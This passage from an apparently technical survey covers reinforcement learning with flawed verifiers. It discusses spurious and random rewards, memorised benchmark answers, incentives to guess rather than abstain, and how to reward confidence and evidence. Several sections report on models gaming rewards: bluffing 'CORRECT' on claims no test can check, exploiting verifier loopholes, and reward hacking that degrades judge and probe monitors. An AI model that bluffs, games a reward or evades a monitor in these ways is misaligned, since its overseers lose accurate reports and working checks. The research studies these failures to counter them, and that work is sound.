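| What the phrase does | Initial frequency f | C | f · C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a subtotal into the next step | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
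| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy in these experiments follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, which equals f(1 − f) · (c₁ − c₀), the push that a perfect verifier would give the feature. However, the harm in the table doesn't rise or fall steadily with this product, since the most and least harmful phrases both have small negative values. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors. Common features that go with wrong answers cause a collapse, while rare ones tend to fade. Features that go with right answers lead to a plateau whether they start out common or rare.

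The formula alone doesn't explain why a rare harmful phrase fades, since the faulty checker accepts every answer that contains it. The model probably learns to add correctly before it learns to use the phrase. Answers without the phrase then pass too, so including it no longer earns more reward.

The starting model therefore matters as much as the checker. An instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model never wrote the programming word, so it learned normally under the checker that ruined the other two models. The models did not exploit that word when the checker accepted it only half the time. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same plateaus and collapses. But all these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers planted.

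Real verifiers can have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases. During training against it, 94% of the model's outputs became one such phrase. In another study they cite, researchers used GRPO to train a model against a process reward model, and 43% of the reward gain vanished when they rephrased the answers. Rephrasing is a practical test for this problem because it changes an answer's wording but not its content.

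### Gains from random rewards

If a trainer assigns rewards by coin toss, a₁ equals a₀ for every feature and the average push is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found large gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with GRPO. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
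| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the improvement came from a habit that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes a short program and predicts its output without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the others. After training on random rewards, the model used code in over 90% of its answers.

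Code reasoning affects this model's accuracy, so it is more than a surface feature. When Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of code, the model's accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to favour code to clipping, which limits how far a reused batch can move the model. If the limit is 20%, then once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect on it but penalties still do. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only rewards have an effect. Random rewards and penalties cancel inside these limits, and outside them the token moves back towards its old probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability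 of 0.85. It can never exceed the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take its probability to 1.02, but it can still fall below the lower limit and get pushed back up. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model already writes with high probability.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, code reasoning no longer increased reliably, and accuracy improved in some runs and worsened in others. The mechanism is still unsettled. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. They derive limits on the clipping effect and conclude that it makes the model more certain without giving it a useful signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

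### Memorised answers

Another possibility is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed no problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

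Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on arithmetic problems they had just generated. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal ones, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The comparison slightly favours correct rewards, because they gave partial credit for close answers while the random rewards were 0 or 1.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. During training on wrong answers, the model assigned increasingly high probability to the correct MATH-500 answers, while its predictions of the full text got worse. Llama's predictions of both got worse. Yan and colleagues then restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 and tested the model on problems it had newly learned to solve. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 problems but stayed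 at 70% on those from LiveMathBench.

This is good evidence that recall contributes, but recall doesn't account for the whole gain. The untrained model already scored 78% on the same MATH-500 problems, so restoring the layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened a small set of neurons only when a detector found signs of memorisation. The model then failed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 problems it had newly solved.

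Random rewards can also help on problems that the model could not have memorised. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had trained on a further five billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. When the later version wrote the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version wrote them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier version gained 0.6.

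In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without that instruction. Training could evidently bring out skills the model already had but wasn't using, even when there was no question to answer.

The best results in these experiments need careful interpretation. Among runs that gained 4.5 points on average, one rose from 13.5% to 80%. Mao and colleagues needed problems with known answers to find that run. Picking the best of many random runs therefore still uses verdicts, but after the runs have finished.

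### Why verdicts still matter

These gains don't show that a trainer doesn't need correct verdicts. Part of the improvement on MATH-500 comes from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowers the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restores the accuracy it has without that format. Chaudhry's format-only control showed a similar effect.

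Correct rewards have a clearer advantage on newer problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than Shao and colleagues' other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained the same Qwen model and tested it on five benchmarks, two of them newer than the model. Training with random reference answers left it 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

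Random rewards don't distinguish habits that improve accuracy from habits that reduce it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less. In the mathematics model, the same reward first increased code reasoning, then reduced it as the model got better at solving problems in words. In OLMo2-7B, which didn't use code, only rewarding correct answers brought a significant gain.

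The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control. On MATH-500, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of learning from successes and from failures, which used the same model and problems from the same collection. Their methods may still differ as they report, but the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much new mathematics the model learned.

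### How a feature spreads between prompts

If one logit affects how often a feature appears on many prompts, its gradient is the average of f(1 − f) · (a₁ − a₀) over those prompts, where f is the fraction of answers with the feature and a₁ and a₀ are the acceptance rates with and without it. A prompt where the feature rarely appears therefore has little influence. Suppose a phrase raises the acceptance rate by 60 points on two prompts and lowers it by 20 points on eight others. If half the answers to every prompt contain the phrase, the average gradient is −0.010 and the phrase becomes rarer. If the phrase appears in half the answers to the first two prompts but only 5% of answers to the other eight, the gradient is +0.022 and the phrase becomes more common.

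Li and colleagues found the same dependence in their multiplication experiments, where the feature was a particular wrong answer. In their main setup, initial training had concentrated each wrong answer's probability on the problems where it was accepted. An answer accepted on a quarter of the problems had 68% of its probability on those problems, so training on the others did little to suppress it. With GRPO and groups of eight, wrong answers' share of all accepted answers fell by 10 percentage points when each was accepted on a single problem and rose by 66 points when the same one was accepted on every problem. The break-even point was acceptance on about 27% of the problems. When they instead started from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often on every problem, training at their standard learning rate suppressed it unless it was accepted on all of them.

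A KL penalty can hinder this correction. In theory, the best model under such a penalty keeps the original ratio of right to wrong among accepted answers. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, a strong penalty stopped training from suppressing the wrong answers and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This reward scored style, so it was closer to a preference score than to a check of correctness. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", which amounts to estimating a₁ − a₀. Answers with either word scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

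The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the personality, where the personality's reward didn't apply. OpenAI attributes this to transfer between prompts, and adds that reusing a model's answers as examples to imitate can reinforce such a habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

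## Claims the verifier cannot check or the model cannot support

A stray mention of a goblin does little harm, but a verifier's verdicts can also reinforce the habit of stating things without a basis. A claim is unsupported if neither the model's knowledge nor any available evidence or check backs it up. An unsupported claim can still be true. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, but the correct guess is as unsupported as the wrong ones.

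| Claim | Example | What an automatic check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| False | The model gives the wrong birthday | That the answer is wrong |
| True, but without a basis | The model guesses a birthday and happens to be right | That the answer is right, but not that it was a guess |
| Beyond the available check | The model declares a program free of bugs, and every test passes | Nothing either way |

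Comparing answers with a reference detects the wrong birthday but rewards the lucky guess as if the model had known the answer. For the program, the designer has to choose a reward without knowing whether the claim is true.

### Why a simple verdict favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such guesses to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

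Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else discourages this. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever p is above zero.

Under GRPO, the effect on a single group can be large. Suppose seven of eight answers to the birthday question are "I don't know" and one is a guessed date that happens to be correct. The date gets a weight of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so the update teaches the model to guess. If the date is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, so the group provides no learning signal to discourage the wrong guess.

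Common tests create the same incentive for developers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes far fewer errors.

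### When abstaining is better

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that an answer would be right, answering has an expected reward of

p − λ · (1 − p)

This is above zero exactly when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The table applies the rule to a question that the model would get right 60% of the time.

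| Penalty λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected reward at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

The penalty λ is also the number of right answers worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer. If the model abstains on 100 questions with p = 0.6, it gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, or 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. Abstaining on these questions is therefore worthwhile at λ = 3 but not at λ = 1.

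The trainer doesn't need to know p to apply the rule, because the group of answers supplies an estimate. If a group of G answers contains c right and w wrong ones, its average reward is (c − λw)/G. Abstentions earn 0, so after mean-centring their weight is

(λw − c)/G

This is positive exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts, c/(c + w), is below λ/(1 + λ). Suppose that three of eight answers are right, two are wrong and three abstain:

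| Penalty λ | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Weight of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +0.88 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +1.38 | −2.63 | +0.38 |

Here 60% of the attempts are right, so training discourages abstention at λ = 1 and encourages it at λ = 3.

A trainer can get the same result by paying for abstention instead of charging for errors. In this version a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t = λ/(1 + λ), and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each reward and dividing by 1 − t gives back 1, 0 and −λ. GRPO's own centring and scaling cancel both changes, so the two versions produce identical weights. The penalty that corresponds to a threshold of t is t/(1 − t), which is 3 for a threshold of 0.75. (The 2025 paper lists 2 by mistake.)

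No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that one model can learn to guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also tested a safeguard in which four leading models each wrote two answers to every SimpleQA question and abstained if the two disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

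### Three-way rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to λ = 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-way reward that also gave −1 to abstentions. The table averages results over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

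| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

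The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Without documents, it made both models give more right answers and more wrong ones than before training. The three-way reward led to 5.7 to 10.3 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-way reward, and 28.9 to 57.7 points fewer wrong ones. The models avoided between three and eight wrong answers for each right answer they lost, far more than the one needed to break even at λ = 1.

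The loss in right answers is larger on hard questions than on average. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen with documents answered 22.8% of questions correctly after two-way training and 8.4% after three-way training, while its wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 9.0%.

Imitation works less well than the three-way reward. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned models to say "I don't know" to every question they had failed in all 256 attempts. Without documents, Qwen then answered 11.3% of questions wrongly, close to the 12.9% with the three-way reward, but it answered only 9.8% correctly, about half as many as with that reward.

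A penalty that is too high can stop a model from answering at all. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with several values of the penalty λ. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so by the threshold rule it should keep answering as long as λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With a penalty of around 9, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of new problems, losing about seven right answers for every three wrong ones it avoided. With a penalty of around 3, slightly above the threshold, the model kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training.

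Such a collapse is hard to reverse, because when every answer in a group is an abstention, GRPO gets no signal that the model could now answer correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov describe two newer methods that address this. KARL lets the model explore first and adjusts its abstention in a separate stage; its developers found that a fixed three-way reward locks in early over-abstention. AWA-RL changes the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.

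### Ranking answers by confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence, so that the user can choose a cutoff later. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward a model for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They call the method Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). The trainer pools the answers to many questions and ranks them by stated confidence, with rank 1 for the lowest. In a pool of N answers, the answer with rank r gets the factor

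α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

It earns +α if it is right and −α if it is wrong. With four answers, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Second highest | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| Highest | +2.08 | −2.08 |

GRPO then compares the answers to each question as usual. Even a group of eight right answers now produces an update, because their confidence differs.

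Luo and colleagues compared RLSR with plain RLVR and with RLCR, a method that reduces the reward by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. Of each model's most confident 10% of answers, 66.0% were right for RLSR, 53.5% for RLCR and 45.5% for RLVR. On other datasets RLSR scored 62.0%, not far above the untrained model's 59.1%.

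The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its actual chance of being right. On the HotPotQA tests, RLSR's average calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR. The reward may be part of the cause. An answer that is right with probability p and stated with confidence α has an expected reward of (2p − 1) · α, so stating higher confidence increases the expected reward whenever p is above one half.

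A strict confidence cutoff can withhold most of a model's right answers. In a test on medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues chose a cutoff for each model that was meant to give at least 75% accuracy, then applied it to 1,273 new questions. The RLSR model answered only 38 of them (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). It would have got about 58% right if it had answered every question, so the cutoff withheld about 96% of its right answers, or roughly 1.3 right answers for each wrong one avoided. With its own cutoff, the RLCR model answered 18 questions and got 13 right. With so few answers, the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. No cutoff brought plain RLVR to 75%, because it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

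### Teaching a model to question its first answer

VeriFY, which Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, introduced in February 2026, uses imitation and a mask instead of a reward. It teaches a model to test its own answer before committing to it. For each training question, they build a verification trace with five stages, followed by a final response:

1. The model answers the question. Asked for the capital of Canada, it might say Toronto.
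2. A larger model writes a verification question about the same fact, such as which Canadian city houses the Parliament.
3. The model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer. It might say Ottawa.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree.

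If the two answers agree, the model gives that answer as its final response. Otherwise, it abstains. Altinisik and colleagues keep a trace only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. In the Canadian example, the model therefore learns to abstain even if its second answer was Ottawa. After training, the model writes all the stages itself.

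Imitating the whole trace would also train the model to say that Toronto is the capital. Altinisik and colleagues therefore mark each stage j with Hⱼ = 1 if it contains a false answer and Hⱼ = 0 if it doesn't. They check answers to the original question against the reference and have two other models judge the answer to the verification question. If ℓⱼ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in stage j, given everything before it, the three versions of the loss are:

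no masking: L = −Σ ℓⱼ, over all stages

minimal masking: L = −Σ ℓⱼ, over stages with Hⱼ = 0

span masking: L = −Σ ℓⱼ, over stages after the last one with Hⱼ = 1

If only the first answer is false, minimal and span masking both mask just that stage. If the second answer is also false, span masking covers everything up to and including it, while minimal masking leaves the verification question and any true answer in between unmasked. The masked text stays in the context, as in VGGM, but here the mask depends on judged errors instead of the position of the last "Wait!".

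The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training. "Withheld" is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the new one declined to answer. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions for two values of λ.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
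| Original model | 58.5% | 40.8% | n/a | 17.7 | −63.9 |
| Imitating "I don't know" after wrong answers | 46.6% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| Self-consistency check | 50.0% | 16.4% | 8.6% | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 49.3% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 36.1 | 9.7 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 54.4% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 36.9 | 1.9 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 55.5% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 35.9 | −3.3 |

All versions of VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers. The trace itself seems to help, since unmasked VeriFY produced as many wrong answers as the simpler imitation method but 2.7 points more right answers.

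The effect of the mask is less clear. Altinisik and colleagues argue that it stops training from reinforcing false statements. But compared with no masking, minimal masking raised this model's right answers by 5.1 points and its wrong answers by 4.3, so it mainly made the model abstain less. Minimal masking is the better choice if λ is below about 1.2 and the worse one above that. Right and wrong answers also both rose for four of the other seven models. For the remaining three (the two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B), right answers rose and wrong answers fell, which fits Altinisik and colleagues' explanation better.

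The self-consistency check needs no training. The model writes its most probable answer and several randomly sampled ones, and it abstains unless at least half of the samples agree with the first answer. Using the check on Gemma-2-2B instead of VeriFY with minimal masking would lose four right answers for each wrong one avoided. On Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY gave slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the check reduced wrong answers to 2.1% and right ones to 58.4%, compared with 10.1% and 75.0% for VeriFY, so the check is preferable there if λ is above about 2.1. The check works badly when the model can't judge whether two answers agree. With Qwen2.5-3B, it withheld about 73% of the answers that the model had originally got right, compared with about 15% for VeriFY.

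VeriFY is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, only 42.4% of the answers Gemma-2-2B still gave after minimal masking were correct, compared with 31.4% for the original model. The self-consistency check reached 47.5%, but did so by withholding more correct answers.

A model also seems to need training traces that reflect its own knowledge. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Gemma-2-9B, Qwen abstained on only 0.3% of questions. The traces contain abstentions on questions where Gemma was unsure, but Qwen may be unsure about different ones.

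### A verdict that no test can confirm

In all of these experiments the trainer has a reference answer. *Honesty Is a Race* also studies claims that the reward cannot check this way. In its opening example, a model sees a Python function and must call it CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. One function should return the nth term of an arithmetic sequence but multiplies the common difference by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9, which proves the bug. No test can confirm CORRECT, so the reward for that answer is always b, while the reward for a working counterexample is r.

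| Program | Model answers CORRECT | Model answers BUGGY |
|---|---|---|
| Has a bug | b, always | r if the counterexample works, otherwise 0 |
| Has no bug | b, always | 0 |

On a program with a bug, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty pays better when

pr/b > 1

For a model with p = 0.66, r/b must exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.52. If the reward for a working counterexample is only 1.39 times the reward for CORRECT, then pr/b is 0.92 and bluffing has the higher expected reward. The abstention threshold is a special case of the condition pr/b > 1. Adding λ to every reward gives b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer, so the condition becomes p > λ/(1 + λ). Abstaining is an honest answer, though, while CORRECT may be a bluff.

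Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on the abstention task, and on a logic task called Datalog. In Datalog, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. On this task, they rewarded unproved claims that a statement follows, to imitate the uncheckable CORRECT. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 ended collapsed. They used mean-centring alone. Dividing by the standard deviation too, as GRPO does, would move the threshold, and for one of their models the new threshold would be r = b.

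The rule leaves out the programs that have no bug. On those, CORRECT is right, and learning to say it there makes the model say it more often on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction for this, so that a training step increases honesty only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c)/(W_t · b)

Here p̃ is the success rate of the attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY, and W_o is the same sum over the correct programs. The reward gap between the right and wrong verdicts on a correct program is c, which equals b in the code task. Finally, s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other.

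Suppose there are equally many programs of each kind, h is 0.5 for every program, and s is 1. Then κ is 1, and honesty grows only if p̃r/b exceeds 2. Once the model calls correct programs correct 95% of the time, h(1 − h) for those programs falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. If nothing else has changed, κ is then 0.19, and p̃r/b only has to exceed 1.19. A run slightly above the threshold should therefore bluff more at first and recover later. Honesty in the code runs at pr/b = 1.25 did fall almost to zero, and it was still recovering when training ended.

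Training only on buggy programs removes κ. In the one run that did this, honesty rose immediately, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

### Why checking the counterexamples matters

To separate the effect of the check from the effect of the reward, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded the verdict BUGGY, or its Datalog equivalent, at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same as with the checker at the start, but better counterexamples did not increase it. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine randomly rewarded models collapsed. With the checker, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two ended in between.

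The checker helped because it rewarded improvement. In the runs that started at pr/b = 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to at least 0.86, raising pr/b above 1. The race in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. If the model stops attempting counterexamples before it gets good at them, the checker has no attempts left to reward.

Raising the reward for counterexamples also has a limit, because it makes models more likely to label correct programs BUGGY. Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements put this limit at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At 3, the figures fell to 45% and 52%, from 80% and 74% before training, so the models falsely labelled about half of the correct programs BUGGY.

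One proposal is to reward the model generously until its success rate, p, has risen, and then cut the reward. In a test on the Datalog model, which started at p = 0.66, a first stage that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations raised p to 0.77. At r/b = 1.39, this made p × r/b 1.07 instead of 0.92, and the model ended 78–82% honest in three runs. Without the first stage, it ended 20–47% honest. The first stage is possible in Datalog because a proof can back either verdict. In the code task, rewarding only counterexamples would give the model no reason ever to say CORRECT.

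The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one Datalog model's internal activations before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. In the collapsed models, it ranked a true statement above an unprovable one 92–99% of the time. The experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code setting had only one run, so the exact ratios may not carry over to larger models.

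### Claims that have to rest on evidence

When a model can search for documents, a right answer can still be unsupported if the model does not use the documents it finds. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports this in medical question answering. Training on answer correctness alone raised the correctness score by 0.60 but lowered the score for factual support by 0.43. The average of five such scores still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, which masked the decline. This model was evidently answering mostly from memory. Replacing the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones lowered its accuracy by 5 points, compared with 17 points for a model whose reward also covered faithfulness to the evidence.

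One remedy is to reward agreement between each claim and the supplied documents, as *EvidenceRL* (2026) does. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns against penalising the share of claims that are false. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true but trivial claims reduces the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. Baichuan-M3 therefore weights each claim by how much it contributes to the answer. It also adjusts the factuality penalty according to how well the answer performs the task.

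The checker can introduce errors. According to *MARCH* (2026), a model that sees the question, the documents and the answer together tends to approve an answer because it is coherent. MARCH's checker instead receives each claim as a question and answers it from the documents alone, without seeing the original answer.

Citations allow a stricter check, because the record of the model's searches shows exactly which papers it retrieved. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write and answer peer reviews, and penalizes the whole attempt by −1 if any reference is missing from that record. Correctly citing a real paper from memory, without retrieving it, also triggers the penalty, so the rule suppresses some true citations. It also makes long reference lists risky. If each citation has a 2% chance of failing the check, a review with ten citations has an 18% chance of being penalized.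 The same problem arises in any long text with many claims, including the biographies discussed in the next section.

Requiring evidence for every step also excludes some right answers. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) examined three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and found no complete chain of evidence leading to the reference answer for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Kwon and colleagues removed these questions before training a separate model to check each reasoning step against the passages. This checker raised average accuracy by 8.8 points when it was used while another model was answering. When the answering models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. A reward that required a complete chain would give no credit for right answers to the removed questions, even where the only gap was in the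 passages supplied.

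## Filtering, penalising or redirecting flagged answers

A check on evidence or citations usually supplements the task verifier. It then acts as a monitor, a second checker that flags unwanted behaviour even in answers the task verifier accepts. The developer must decide where to use the monitor.

| Method | What happens to a flagged answer |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes it from a fixed training set |
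| Screening | The trainer leaves it out of the update during reinforcement learning |
| Penalty | The trainer lowers its reward |
| Redirection | It changes only parameters that the developer later deletes |
| Output filtering | The user never sees it, and the model stays as it was |

### What an output filter lets through

Output filtering needs no training, like the self-consistency check that sometimes did better than VeriFY. Suppose a share c of the model's answers is correct. The filter blocks a share FNR of the correct answers and passes a share FPR of the wrong ones. Coverage is the share of all answers that pass, and precision is the share of passing answers that are correct:

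coverage = c · (1 − FNR) + (1 − c) · FPR

precision = c · (1 − FNR) / coverage

If half of 100 answers are correct, the FNR is 10% and the FPR is 5%, then 45 correct answers and 2.5 wrong ones pass. Coverage is 47.5% and precision is about 95%. With the same filter, precision depends heavily on how often the model is right:

| Correct before filtering | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 48.6% |
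| 50% | 47.5% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 85.8% | 99.7% |

This matters if the system keeps generating answers until one passes. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. With a single attempt per question, overall precision is still 94.7%, because the filter blocks most answers to the hard questions. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an answer that passes, and overall precision falls to 74%, the average of 99.7% on the easy questions and 48.6% on the hard ones.

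The two error rates also describe only the answers used to measure them. Suppose the filter blocks every wrong answer except the 5% that share a feature it fails to detect. If the developer rewards the model for passing the filter, that feature can spread. Once half of the wrong answers have it, the FPR is 50%. If half of all answers are still correct, precision falls from 95% to 64%. A developer who tracked only coverage would see an improvement, because the share of answers that pass rises from 47.5% to 70%.

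Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed such a shift. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the reward and penalised answers that a judge model flagged. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Training against one judge and filtering the outputs with another is therefore less safe than it seems.

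A monitor can also get worse without any visible sign. In one of their runs, the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model never exploited the loophole in that run, but the share of a set of known hacks that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48% afterwards.

### Removing hacked examples before training

In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming version with a loophole that lets an answer pass the test without solving the puzzle. The paper calls such a pass a hack. The ordinary training reward depends on the test and the answer's format, while a separate check of the arithmetic shows which passes are genuine.

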